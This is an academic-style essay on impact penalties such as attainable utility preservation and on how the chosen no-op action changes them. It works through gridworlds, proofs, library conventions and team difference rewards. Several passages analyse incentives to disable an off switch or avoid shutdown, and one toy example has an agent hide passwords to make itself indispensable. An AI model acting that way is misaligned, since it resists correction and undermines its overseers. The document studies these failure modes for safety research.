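Papers on impact penalties differ in how they define doing nothing. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) use a baseline in which the AI was never deployed. To make this precise, they imagine that the AI's start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The baseline is what one would expect of the world given that the gas blocked the signal, so the definition doesn't refer to any action by the AI.

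Armstrong and Levinstein point out that people would notice if an AI failed and would probably just try to turn it on again. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running. Its decisions would then be the only visible source of impact.

Krakovna and colleagues mention this definition but use a policy that always takes the no-op, which they assume matches being off for one step. The conveyor belts complicate that assumption because a belt moves after each agent action. If the program sent no action, the belt would presumably stop, as an Atari emulator does. The no-op matches a switched-off agent only if we imagine that the belt keeps running when the agent is off. That is sensible for a restaurant, but it comes from our knowledge of restaurants, not from the code.

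Turner and colleagues assume that the agent "does nothing" under ∅, but they don't specify whether it is idle, switched off or absent, and the difference can matter. In one of their gridworlds, a pallet moves towards a person and the agent can block it. If the agent is already standing in the way, choosing ∅ presumably leaves the pallet blocked, because an idle agent still takes up space. The pallet would get through if nobody had deployed the agent.

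Vika treats the inaction baseline as analogous to never deploying the agent. For the vase on the belt, the two match as long as the agent starts out of the way, because nobody in the room reacts to its presence. Marklund and colleagues avoid relying on this match by using their matrix P_∅.

With language models it is even less clear what ∅ should be. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest an empty string as an output we would consider doing nothing. Later in the review, they also call it a no-op when ChatGPT says it isn't designed for a certain kind of conversation, though a user would notice the difference between that refusal and an empty reply.

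All of these definitions have trouble when somebody else would act in the agent's place. The *low impact* entry, which credits Armstrong with noticing this problem, describes two AIs with the same task, each ready to take over if the other fails. If either did nothing, the other would do the work, so each counts its own impact as almost zero, even though together they may change a great deal.

### Five gridworlds and seven agents

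Turner and colleagues tested AUP by removing or changing one part at a time, a method called ablation. Each of their five gridworlds has a different side effect to avoid:

- Options: pushing a crate into a corner, where the agent can't get it out again.
- Damage: bumping into a person who paces back and forth.
- Correction: disabling an off switch that would otherwise end the episode.
- Offset: rescuing a vase from a belt and then putting it back.
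- Interference: stopping the pallet on its way to the person.

The agent earned 1 point for completing its task. The researchers deducted 2 points for the side effect when they judged its performance, but the agent never observed this deduction. It had 30 auxiliary reward functions, which assigned random numbers between 0 and 1 to the states, and it learned their values over 6,000 episodes. The discount factor was 0.996 and λ was 0.67. All agents except the standard and model-free ones planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment.

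| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
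| Standard, no penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The failures in the last two columns match the conveyor-belt results. The starting-state agent blocked the pallet, and the two agents with an inaction baseline put the vase back. Turner and colleagues think relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses, but they didn't run that version.

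In Correction, repeating ∅ can greatly change the penalty. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for each step the agent stays on, disabling the switch now incurs a penalty of just 1 before scaling, because the agent could still disable it after one ∅. If the comparison continues with ∅ until the episode ends, the difference is 1 / (1 − 0.996), or 250. The agent without a model couldn't calculate such rollouts, and it disabled the switch unless λ was above 1. With λ above 1, however, it never ended an episode by reaching a goal, because doing so would have earned it 1 − λ points, a negative number.

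In every gridworld, Turner and colleagues used the actions up, down, left, right and ∅. Their ablation changed the baseline and the way of counting differences, but not which action was ∅. Even the agent with the starting-state baseline used the same ∅ in its rollouts and in SCALE. They found that rollout length didn't affect the results, provided the rollouts were long enough for the relevant interaction to occur.

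Krakovna and colleagues also kept the same no-op while varying the baseline, the measure of distance, the discount factor and whether gains counted. Both sets of experiments are good evidence that it matters when the comparison applies ∅, but neither tests whether it matters which action ∅ is. In rooms like these, staying put while the belt runs is such an obvious no-op that the researchers had little reason to try another.

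### When the penalty becomes a charge on good states

A later version of AUP drops the auxiliary goals and penalizes the agent for becoming better able to do its own task. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed that under certain assumptions this amounts to penalizing the agent for being in good states.

Let V(s) be the value of state s, the discounted total the agent can earn from there by acting as well as possible. Shah assumes that the environment is deterministic, with T(s, a) as the next state, and that the task reward depends only on the current state. If the penalty is divided by a constant, which we can absorb into λ, the agent receives

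R_AUP(s, a) = R(s) − λ · max(V(T(s, a)) − V(T(s, ∅)), 0).

Now suppose ∅ freezes the environment, so that T(s, ∅) = s. Suppose also that the agent never picks an action worse than ∅, which makes the maximum unnecessary. At step i, the agent then receives

R(s_i) − λ · (V(s_{i+1}) − V(s_i)).

The value V(s_i) of each state after the first appears twice in the discounted sum over all steps. It counts against the agent on the step into the state, with weight γ^{i−1}, and in the agent's favour on the step out of it, with weight γ^i. These terms combine to a penalty of λγ^{i−1}(1 − γ)V(s_i). The value of the first state is left over, but it is the same for every plan. The agent therefore behaves as if each later state s carried a penalty of kV(s), where k = λ(1 − γ)/γ.

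The lift meets these assumptions if "hold" is ∅ and the program earns its point for each step that begins on floor 3. With γ = 0.9, the three floors are worth 8.1, 9 and 10. Climbing from floor 1 to floor 3 earns 8.1 points but incurs a penalty of 0.9λ on the first step and λ on the second, or 1.8λ in total after discounting. If λ is above 4.5, the program does best to leave the car on floor 1, even though the climb destroys nothing. Shah thought this resembled satisficing, in which an agent settles for a good enough result, more than a measure of impact.

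The derivation fails in a moving environment when it replaces V(T(s, ∅)) with V(s). Suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt, and the agent earns 1 point for every step that begins with the vase whole. With γ = 0.9, the present state is worth 10, because the agent can still save the vase. Saving it leads to another state worth 10, so the formula with V(s) gives no penalty. But ∅ leads to a broken vase, worth 0, so the actual penalty is 10λ, and at any λ above 0.9 the agent would let the vase break. In general, the simplified formula leaves out the change in value under ∅, which depends on what ∅ does.

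The assumption of constant scaling matters too. The version of AUP that Shah examined divides the penalty by V(s) − Q(s, ∅), the amount the agent loses by idling for one step. If the agent takes an optimal action that is better than ∅, this loss is γ times the difference in the penalty. Their ratio is therefore 1/γ, and the scaled penalty for each such step is λ/γ, no matter how much the agent gains. This holds even if the environment changes on its own.

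### Newer methods with the same assumption

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) adapted AUP to a gridworld based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. The agent can move in four directions, smash the vats next to it or choose "noop", which leaves it where it is. Its side-effect penalty averages how far Q_i(s, a) falls below Q_i(s, ∅) across random auxiliary goals.

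A separate term rewards the agent for helping others. It applies the same formula to the other character's state to measure how much better off that character would be after action a than after ∅, so the no-op is the baseline for help as well as for damage.

In a room with a person trapped in a vat, agents trained with the task reward and the side-effect penalty left 99.7% of the vats whole but rescued the person only 0.3% of the time. With the helping term added, they rescued the person 99.8% of the time. Tong and colleagues also varied the weights of the two terms but kept the same no-op. Nothing in these rooms moves by itself, so the no-op changes nothing except the step count. If we ignore that count, the no-op is a natural choice, at least by the unchanged-state test.

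*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a form of AUP in a design for an assistant that accepts correction and shutdown. The assistant's three real options are to act, to wait for a human's decision or to switch itself off. Instead of using one of these as the no-op, Nayebi introduces a "symbolic inaction" that leaves the state unchanged by definition and exists only inside the penalty calculation.

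This guarantees that the no-op passes the unchanged-state test, but the assistant can never choose the no-op. As a result, the penalty also compares the assistant's beliefs before and after its action. If the state included Krakovna's sushi, and the person ate it while the assistant waited, the assistant would be penalized for the missing dish, just as it would under the starting-state baseline.

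## One corridor, two do-nothing actions: how the penalty changes

The experiments on impact penalties used the same action as ∅ throughout. To see how another choice would change the penalty, we can return to the walled corridor with cells 1 to 5, now without a current. "Left" and "right" move the agent one cell, and "stay" leaves it where it is. The agent is in cell 3. Its designer uses attainable utility preservation (AUP) and must choose one of the three actions as ∅.

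The designer also chooses two auxiliary reward functions. One gives 1 point for every step that begins in cell 1, and the other does the same for cell 5. The discount factor is 0.9.

### The calculation

For the cell-1 goal, an agent that stays in cell 1 collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points. Each extra cell away delays these points by one step, which multiplies their value by 0.9, so cells 1 to 5 are worth 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 and 6.561. A step that begins in cell 3 earns nothing for this goal, so Q is 0.9 times the value of the cell the action leads to. For example, "left" leads to cell 2, which gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. For the cell-5 goal, the cells have the same values in reverse order.

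| Action in cell 3 | Next cell | Q, cell-1 goal | Q, cell-5 goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 2 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.561 |
| stay | 3 | 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 | 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 |
| right | 4 | 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.561 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |

PENALTY adds up how far an action's two Q values are from those of ∅, and SCALE adds up the Q values of ∅ itself. If ∅ is "stay", the results are:

- PENALTY(left) = |8.1 − 7.29| + |6.561 − 7.29| = 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.539
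- PENALTY(stay) = 0
- PENALTY(right) = |6.561 − 7.29| + |8.1 − 7.29| = 0.729 + 0.81 = 1.539
- SCALE = 7.29 + 7.29 = 14.58

If ∅ is "left", they become:

- PENALTY(left) = 0
- PENALTY(stay) = |7.29 − 8.1| + |7.29 − 6.561| = 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.539
- PENALTY(right) = |6.561 − 8.1| + |8.1 − 6.561| = 1.539 + 1.539 = 3.078
- SCALE = 8.1 + 6.561 = 14.661

Now suppose the task gives a reward of 0.1 each time the agent moves right and nothing otherwise. With λ = 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used, the agent receives the task reward minus 0.67 × PENALTY / SCALE.

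| Action | Task reward | Total if ∅ is "stay" | Total if ∅ is "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0 | 0 − 0.0707 = −0.0707 | 0 |
| stay | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0.0703 = −0.0703 |
| right | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.0707 = 0.0293 | 0.1 − 0.1407 = −0.0407 |

An agent that looks one step ahead goes right in the first case and left in the second, even though the corridor, the task and the auxiliary goals are the same in both. If ∅ were "right", moving right would incur no penalty and earn the full 0.1.

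The agent's later moves differ too. With ∅ on "stay", it moves right twice and remains at the right-hand wall. With ∅ on "left", it walks to cell 1, where the wall gives "left" the same effect as "stay". The penalty for moving right from there is 0.066, less than the 0.1 reward, so the agent steps into cell 2. There "left" is the best action again, and the agent goes back and forth between the two cells forever. Planning further ahead doesn't help, because moving right from cell 1 is the only action in the corridor whose reward exceeds its penalty under this ∅.

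### How much depends on ∅

When ∅ is "stay", the agent in cell 3 goes right if λ is below 0.95 and stays put if λ is higher. When ∅ is "left", it goes right only if λ is below 0.48 and goes left if λ is higher.

Naiff and Goel describe the AUP penalty as a distance, which gives a limit on how much redesignation can change it. We can treat each action's Q values as coordinates, so that "left" is the point (8.1, 6.561), "stay" is (7.29, 7.29) and "right" is (6.561, 8.1). PENALTY is the distance from an action's point to the point for ∅, adding the differences along the two axes. Moving ∅ from action b to action c can therefore change any action's PENALTY by at most the distance between b and c:

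|PENALTY_b(s, a) − PENALTY_c(s, a)| ≤ Σ_i |Q_i(s, b) − Q_i(s, c)|.

This is the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. "Stay" and "left" are 1.539 apart, and the penalty for moving right rises by exactly this amount. If two candidates for ∅ have nearly the same effect on the auxiliary goals, PENALTY hardly changes with the designer's choice between them.

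The penalty also depends on the auxiliary rewards, and even adding a constant to them can change what the agent does. If the designer adds 1 point per step to both, every Q value rises by 10. The differences stay the same, but SCALE grows to 34.58 or 34.661. With ∅ on "left", the penalty for moving right falls to 0.67 × 3.078 / 34.661 = 0.059, and the agent goes right after all. Turner and colleagues prove that such constants make no difference when SCALE is itself a penalty, such as that of some mild action, but the proof doesn't cover the default SCALE used here.

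The choice of ∅ also changes the penalty under rollouts, which repeat ∅ after the action. If ∅ is "stay", the agent remains in the cell it has reached, and the scaled penalty for moving right is the same as before. If ∅ is "left", repeating it takes the agent to the left-hand wall from anywhere in the corridor. An agent that moves right and then left three times ends in cell 1, as does an agent that moves left four times. In any comparison of four steps or more, there is therefore no difference between the actions, and the penalty disappears. With nine-step comparisons like those of Turner and colleagues, an agent with ∅ on "left" would go right and collect its 0.1 as if it had no penalty.

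### Renaming the actions

Suppose the program numbers the actions 0 for "stay", 1 for "left" and 2 for "right", and ∅ is action 0. A programmer then swaps the first two numbers. The effect on the penalty depends on whether ∅ is still "stay" or is still action 0, which is now "left".

| Operation | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 | ∅ | PENALTY for moving right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | stay | left | right | 0 | 1.539 |
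| Renumber, and move ∅ with its action | left | stay | right | 1 | 1.539 |
| Renumber, and leave ∅ at 0 | left | stay | right | 0 | 3.078 |
| Redesignate without renumbering | stay | left | right | 1 | 3.078 |

The second row is only relabelling. The third row looks like relabelling to the programmer, who has just changed some numbers, but it affects the agent in the same way as the redesignation in the fourth row, because in both rows moving left now counts as doing nothing.

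### Why renaming leaves the penalty alone

The result in the second row holds for every MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. A relabelling, as before, is a one-to-one renaming. It gives each state s a new name f(s) and each action a in that state a new name g_s(a), and the transition probabilities P and the auxiliary rewards R_i carry over:

P′(f(s′) | f(s), g_s(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

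R′_i(f(s), g_s(a)) = R_i(s, a).

The claim is that the optimal values carry over too, so that Q′_i(f(s), g_s(a)) = Q_i(s, a).

To prove it, we calculate the values for one goal in rounds. Round 0 counts only the immediate reward, so Q⁰(s, a) = R(s, a). Each later round looks one step further ahead:

Q^(m+1)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q^m(s′, a′).

The round-0 values agree under the old and new names because the rewards do. Now suppose the values agree in round m. In each possible next state, the agent chooses among the same numbers under different names, so the largest is the same. The probabilities of the next states also agree, so the sum contains the same terms, perhaps in a different order. The immediate reward is the same too, so the values agree in round m + 1. By induction they agree in every round. Because γ is below 1, they converge to the optimal values, which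 therefore also agree.

Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023) use the same kind of induction in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* to prove a more general theorem, whose finite version they credit to Ravindran and Barto. Their theorem also covers maps that merge several actions into one, such as the lift's "wait" and "hold" buttons, as long as the rewards and transitions still match. Either button can therefore serve as ∅ without changing any penalty, provided the auxiliary rewards are the same for both.

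PENALTY and SCALE contain nothing but these Q values. If ∅ takes the new name g_s(∅), then

PENALTY′(f(s), g_s(a)) = Σ_i |Q′_i(f(s), g_s(a)) − Q′_i(f(s), g_s(∅))| = PENALTY(s, a),

and SCALE is unchanged for the same reason. The scaled penalty therefore depends on the transition function, the discount factor, the auxiliary rewards and the action that ∅ marks, but not on what anybody calls the actions.

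The theorem also explains why "left" and "right" have equal penalties when ∅ is "stay". Reflecting the corridor swaps cells 1 and 5, "left" and "right", and the two auxiliary goals, but the corridor and the pair of goals are the same as before. The reflection doesn't change ∅ if it is "stay", but changes it to "right" if it is "left". If we ignore the task reward, nothing in the corridor or the pair of goals could justify choosing "left" over "right" as ∅.

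When the new names differ from state to state, ∅ may no longer have a single name. *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a newsvendor who orders newspapers each day based on a forecast. The forecasts for three days are 10, 20 and 15 newspapers, and each order may differ from the forecast by at most one. To make the days look alike, the paper relabels the orders so that 0 means "order as many as the forecast". On the second day, action 0 then means buying 20 newspapers at 5 each, so someone who read 0 as "do nothing" would spend 100.

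### Programs that assume action 0 is the no-op

Programmers do assign the no-op a number. In the learning library Stable-Baselines3, the code for random no-op starts (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*) sends action 0, with a comment that this is assumed to be the no-op. Before sending it, the program checks that the action's name is NOOP and stops if it isn't. The library garage has the same check, and Gymnasium has a similar one.

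Another part of the Stable-Baselines3 code sends action 0 to move the game on when an agent has lost a life but not the game, and it doesn't check the action's name first. With the default settings, the program has already checked the name while preparing the random no-op starts. If a researcher turns those starts off and leaves the other settings alone, the code never checks that action 0 is the no-op.

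The order of an action list can differ even for a single game. For *Elevator Action*, Gymnasium gives a reduced list that begins with NOOP, UP, RIGHT and LEFT, while ALE gives the full list, which begins with NOOP, FIRE, UP and RIGHT. A program that sends action 1 to go up under the first list would fire the gun under the second.

NOOP is number 0 in both lists, so an impact penalty with ∅ fixed at 0 would still work after this change. The same penalty could go wrong outside Atari, because action 0 is not the idle action in Acrobot or in MASA's gridworlds. Fixing ∅ at 0 there would repeat the mistake from the corridor.

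Other gridworld software follows different conventions. In *Action Spaces*, Griddly reserves 0 for a no-op within every type of action, so a game with separate "move" and "gather" actions has a no-op for each. In gym-gridverse's *Source code for gym_gridverse.action*, action 0 moves the agent forward, and the other actions move it, turn it or handle objects. None is a no-op, so a designer would have to add one or use a different baseline, such as an average over the actions.

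An action list may also contain two plausible do-nothing actions. Flatland's *observation actions* describes a railway simulation in which action 0, "Do Nothing", lets a moving train keep moving, while action 4, "Stop", halts it. The two actions have the same effect only when the train is already stationary. Halting a moving train counts as an impact if ∅ is action 0, whereas letting it run counts as one if ∅ is action 4. The name "Do Nothing" is a reason to choose action 0, and the switched-off test would be another if a train keeps rolling when its controller fails. But a designer who thinks of inaction as standing still might choose "Stop".

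Some environments renumber their actions on purpose. *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a gridworld with six buttons. The program shuffles their numbers at the start of each episode to test whether an agent can learn the new order. If one button did nothing and a penalty always used button 0 as ∅, ∅ would be the idle button in only one episode in six.

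Looking up the no-op by name works even if the action numbers change, but only if the name is accurate, and "done" in MiniGrid shows that it may not be. Testing what each action does is safer if the environment is small enough. In the corridor, a program could try each of the three actions from each of the five cells, and those 15 trials would show that "stay" is the only action that never moves the agent.

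### Empowerment and the encoding of actions

Turner and colleagues don't say what kind of encoding they mean when they complain that empowerment is too sensitive to it. *Empowerment* (2013) describes this quantity as a measure of both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control. The formula, as *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) gives it, is

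Σ(s_t) = max_p I(a_t^n; s_{t+n} | s_t),

where Σ is the name of the measure and not a sum. Here a_t^n is a sequence of n actions that starts in state s_t, and s_{t+n} is the state that follows it. The mutual information I is the number of bits that knowing the actions reveals about that state. The maximum is over p, the probabilities with which the agent could choose the sequences.

In the corridor, actions are deterministic, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach. From cell 3 it can reach three cells in one step, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. From cell 1 it can reach two, which gives 1 bit.

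Renaming the actions can't change these numbers. Each way of choosing among the old names has a matching way of choosing among the new ones that gives every outcome the same probability, so the maximum is the same. Adding a second "stay" button doesn't change the maximum either. But if a program skipped the maximization and assumed that the agent pressed each button equally often, the agent would stay put half the time, and the mutual information would fall from 1.58 to 1.5 bits.

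Encoding can also mean how much behaviour the designer packs into one action. Suppose the agent chooses two moves at a time, such as "right, right" or "left, stay". It can still make the same journeys, but one action can now take it from cell 3 to any of the five cells. Its one-action empowerment therefore rises to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. On this reading the complaint is correct. A defender could answer that we should compare empowerment over equal lengths of time, because two single moves also give 2.32 bits.

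Some sensitivity to actions is intended. According to *Empowerment*, the measure depends on the agent's embodiment, so an agent with different controls should get a different result. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) argues that this lets empowerment detect harm that reachability measures miss, because an assistant can take away a bystander's influence while other forces still bring about the same states. For example, if someone jams the corridor's controls so that every action moves the agent right, the agent still gets to cell 5, but its empowerment is zero.

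A similar objection applies to AUP if moves are combined into one action. When ∅ is "stay", an agent that moves from cell 3 to cell 4 and back incurs scaled penalties of 0.106 and 0.105. If "right, left" is a single action and ∅ is "stay, stay", both end in cell 3 and the round trip incurs no penalty. The designer has removed the penalty by measuring it half as often, without changing where the agent can go.

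Unlike empowerment, AUP also depends on which action is chosen as ∅. Changing ∅ from "stay" to "left" doubles AUP's penalty for going right, but the empowerment of cell 3 remains 1.58 bits because its formula contains no ∅.

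## Methods that do without a designated no-op

An impact penalty without ∅ would not depend on which action somebody had marked as the no-op, and designers could use it in environments that have no plausible no-op, such as Cart Pole and slippery FrozenLake. In *Standing Still Is Not an Option*, Eresheim, Kovac and Adrowitzer (2023) argue that existing versions of attainable utility preservation (AUP) suit only tasks in which doing nothing for a step is a valuable option. They introduce four baselines that do not need a no-op and test them on several of the AI safety gridworlds. They report that the new baselines extend AUP to more tasks with only small losses in performance.

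These results are evidence that AUP can work without ∅. They don't make the new reference point natural, since a designer still has to choose among four baselines. The five-cell corridor is small enough for us to calculate what some replacements for ∅ depend on.

### Comparing with the present state or the best action

One method compares the state after each action with the present state instead of with the result of a no-op. Let V_i(s) be the most the agent can earn for auxiliary goal i from state s. The penalty is the sum of the absolute changes in each V_i over one step. In cell 3, both goals are worth 8.1. Moving left changes them to 9 and 7.29, so the penalty is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Moving right swaps the two new values and has the same penalty. "Stay" changes neither value, so its penalty is 0 even though nobody has designated it as the no-op.

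This is another form of the unchanged-state test, and it shares the weakness of Nayebi's symbolic inaction, which is that it penalizes the agent for changes that would have happened anyway, including its own shutdown. In the earlier off-switch example, staying on was worth 250 points for the auxiliary goal. If the agent uses its last chance to disable the switch, the next state is also worth 250 and there is no penalty. If it accepts the shutdown, the next state is worth 0 and the penalty is 250. A comparison with repeated ∅ does nearly the opposite and penalizes the agent for disabling the switch.

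Another replacement is the best action for each goal. V_i(s) is the largest of the values Q_i(s, a), so the penalty

Σ_i (V_i(s) − Q_i(s, a))

measures how much the agent gives up by not pursuing each goal. In cell 3, moving left gives up nothing for the cell-1 goal and 8.1 − 6.561 = 1.539 for the cell-5 goal. Staying gives up 0.81 for each, or 1.62 in total. This makes "stay" the most heavily penalized of the three actions.

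Relabelling or duplicating actions cannot change these numbers, because a second copy of an action never raises the maximum. Once the auxiliary goals are fixed, the reference depends only on the environment. But the formula penalizes delay, and someone who wants an agent to leave things alone would not want it to treat waiting as the worst option.

### Rewards for members of a team

Researchers who train teams of agents also need a reference, though for a different purpose. If every agent receives the team's total as its reward, it can't easily tell how much of that total it earned. A difference reward subtracts what the team would have earned if this one agent had taken some default action c:

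D(a, z) = G(a, z) − G(c, z).

G is the team's total, a is the agent's own action and z stands for everyone else's actions.

In an experiment in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, each agent picks one of seven nights to visit a bar, which is dull with too few guests and unpleasant with too many. The default pick is all zeros, meaning no night at all, which no agent can choose. In an older version of the problem from the physics literature, agents can stay at home, which is represented as one of two "nights".

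A smaller bar illustrates the effect of the default. Suppose it opens three nights a week, and a night with x guests adds x(10 − x) points to the total, so five guests are ideal. Not counting one agent, the bar has 2 guests on Monday, 4 on Tuesday and 6 on Wednesday in week 1, and 2, 7 and 3 in week 2. The table gives that agent's reward for each choice.

| Subtracted from the team's total | Monday, week 1 | Tuesday, week 1 | Wednesday, week 1 | Monday, week 2 |
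|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69 | 65 | 61 | 63 |
| The total if the agent picks no night | 5 | 1 | −3 | 5 |
| The total if the agent picks Wednesday | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The average total over the three nights | 4 | 0 | −4 | 4 |

In week 1, Monday is the best choice in every row, and it always beats Tuesday by 4 points. This holds for any one-step game. For two actions a and b,

D(a, z) − D(b, z) = G(a, z) − G(b, z),

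because G(c, z) appears in both rewards and cancels. The default c can be any action, or no action at all. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states the general condition, which is that the subtracted term must not depend on the agent's own move. A reward of this kind is "factored", meaning that an agent can raise its own reward only by raising the team's total.

The default can still affect how fast the agent learns. Monday is equally crowded in both weeks, yet the team's total for a Monday visit falls from 69 to 63 because other guests have moved between Tuesday and Wednesday. An agent that sees only the total might treat Monday as a worse choice than before. The agent's reward for Monday stays at 5 if the default is no night, but drops from 8 to 2 if the default is Wednesday, because Wednesday has become less crowded.

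Researchers in this field measure the problem by "learnability", the ratio of a reward's sensitivity to the agent's own action to its sensitivity to everyone else's. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* explains that subtracting a default leaves the first sensitivity unchanged and usually makes the second much smaller. The no-night default is also practical, because the agent needs to know only how many people came on its own night. In the example, its reward for Monday is 21 − 16 = 5, whatever happened on the other nights.

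*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* recommends, in principle, choosing the default that maximizes learnability, but for simplicity it uses zero as the 'more or less "natural" choice'. Whether zero is natural depends on how the designer encodes the actions. All zeros means staying away when each night has its own digit, but zero would mean the first night if the nights were numbered from 0 to 6. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* gives zero a meaning that doesn't depend on the encoding. It treats the result of using zero as roughly what the team would have earned if the agent had never existed, which is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline of an AI that nobody deployed.

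In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer later tested a new variant of the reward with a fixed default and the "Aristocrat Utility", which subtracts an average over the agent's possible actions. Both could perform significantly better than their earlier difference rewards, which had already outperformed the team's total. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, the average gives higher learnability, but a fixed default is easier to evaluate. So the choice of default matters in practice even where it can't change which action is best.

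### When the game has more than one step

The proof covers only one step. In a longer game, an agent's early actions can change what the default would lead to later.

Suppose an agent can hide the team's passwords in the first step, which lowers the team's score by 1 point. In the second step the agent works, and the team earns 10 points. If the agent idled in the second step instead, the team would earn 8 points with the passwords and 0 without them. The default is to idle, which in the first step means not hiding the passwords.

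| First step | Team's total | Sum of difference rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the passwords alone | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + (10 − 8) = 2 |
| Hide the passwords | −1 + 10 = 9 | −1 + (10 − 0) = 9 |

The agent does best by making itself indispensable, although this lowers the team's total by a point. If the default in the second step were "work", the sums would be 0 and −1, and the agent would leave the passwords alone. The designer could also keep idling as the default but subtract the total of a run in which the agent idles from the start. That total is 8 whatever the agent does, so the rewards become 2 and 1 and again agree with the team's interests. The two versions differ in the same way as the stepwise and original inaction baselines, but for team rewards the stepwise version causes the problem.

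### Averaging over the agent's own behaviour

COMA, which stands for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, is a method that Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. It needs no default action. It estimates the value Q of what the whole team did, then subtracts an average over everything that one agent might have done instead:

A(a) = Q(a, z) − Σ_b π(b) Q(b, z).

Here π(b) is the probability that the agent's own policy gives to action b. An agent that picks Monday half the time and each of the other two nights a quarter of the time would average 0.5 × 69 + 0.25 × 65 + 0.25 × 61 = 66 in week 1. Its three choices would score 3, −1 and −5.

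Subtracting the average reduces the noise in the learning signal without changing its expected direction, even though the average changes as the agent learns. A policy gradient method adjusts the policy in the direction Σ_a ∇π(a) A(a), where ∇π(a) is how the probability of action a changes with the policy's parameters and A(a) is the action's score. Subtracting the same number B from every score changes this sum by −B Σ_a ∇π(a). This term is zero because the probabilities add to 1, so their changes add to 0.

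### Why AUP is different

AUP also subtracts a reference from each action's value. If it only did that and divided by a fixed number, designating a different action as the no-op, ∅, could not change the agent's choice. In cell 3 of the corridor, the two Q values add up to 14.661 for "left" and "right" and 14.58 for "stay". Whichever action is ∅, subtracting its total leaves "stay" 0.081 below the other two.

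The absolute value removes this protection. It turns the penalty into a distance, so changing the reference point can make one action nearer and another further away. For example, "right" is 1.539 from "stay" but 3.078 from "left".

Dropping the absolute value would defeat much of the penalty's purpose. Moving left gains 0.81 for the cell-1 goal and loses 0.729 for the cell-5 goal, so without absolute values the sum would fall from 1.539 to 0.081. An agent could then offset a large loss in one ability with a gain in another. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adds that penalizing changes in both directions helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. Its version of AUP still requires a "distinguished baseline action".

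### Does an average remove the convention?

A designer might measure AUP's distance from the average Q value of all the actions, which doesn't require designating one of them as ∅. In cell 3, this average is (8.1 + 7.29 + 6.561) / 3 = 7.317 for each goal. "Left" differs from it by 0.783 for one goal and 0.756 for the other, which gives a penalty of 1.539. "Right" has the same penalty by symmetry.

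"Stay" now has a small penalty of 0.054. A step toward a goal raises the discounted value more than a step away lowers it, so the average of moving left and moving right is slightly better for each goal than staying. "Stay" is still by far the least penalized action, even though nobody designated it as the no-op.

Now suppose a programmer lists "left" twice. This gives the agent no new abilities, but half the entries in the list now go left. The averages become 7.513 and 7.128.

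| Reference in cell 3 | left | stay | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ is "stay" | 1.539 | 0 | 1.539 |
| Best action for each goal | 1.539 | 1.620 | 1.539 |
| Average of the three actions | 1.539 | 0.054 | 1.539 |
| Average with "left" listed twice | 1.154 | 0.385 | 1.924 |
| Average for a policy that goes right 80% of the time | 2.616 | 1.077 | 0.462 |

Enough copies of "left" in the list change what the agent does. Suppose the agent looks one step ahead, earns 0.1 for moving right and has λ = 0.67 as before. Suppose also that the designer divides the penalty by the sum of the two averages instead of by SCALE. With n copies of "left", the penalty before this division is (3.078n + 1.539) / (n + 2) for moving right and 4.617 / (n + 2) for moving left. The agent goes right with eight copies or fewer. With nine, its total is −0.0215 for "right" and −0.0192 for "left", so it goes left.

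Published action lists contain duplicates too. In Phoenix, a uniform average over the full Atari list gives moving left three times the weight of pulling the stick straight down, whereas the minimal list gives them equal weight. Averaging therefore removes the need to choose ∅, but the result depends on which action list is used.

A designer could merge duplicates before averaging, which restores the penalties in the table's third row. But merging works only for exact duplicates. If the second "left" button fails to move the agent 1% of the time, it counts as a separate action, and the penalty for moving right rises from 1.539 to 1.920. To merge near-duplicates as well, the designer would have to decide how similar two actions must be to count as one.

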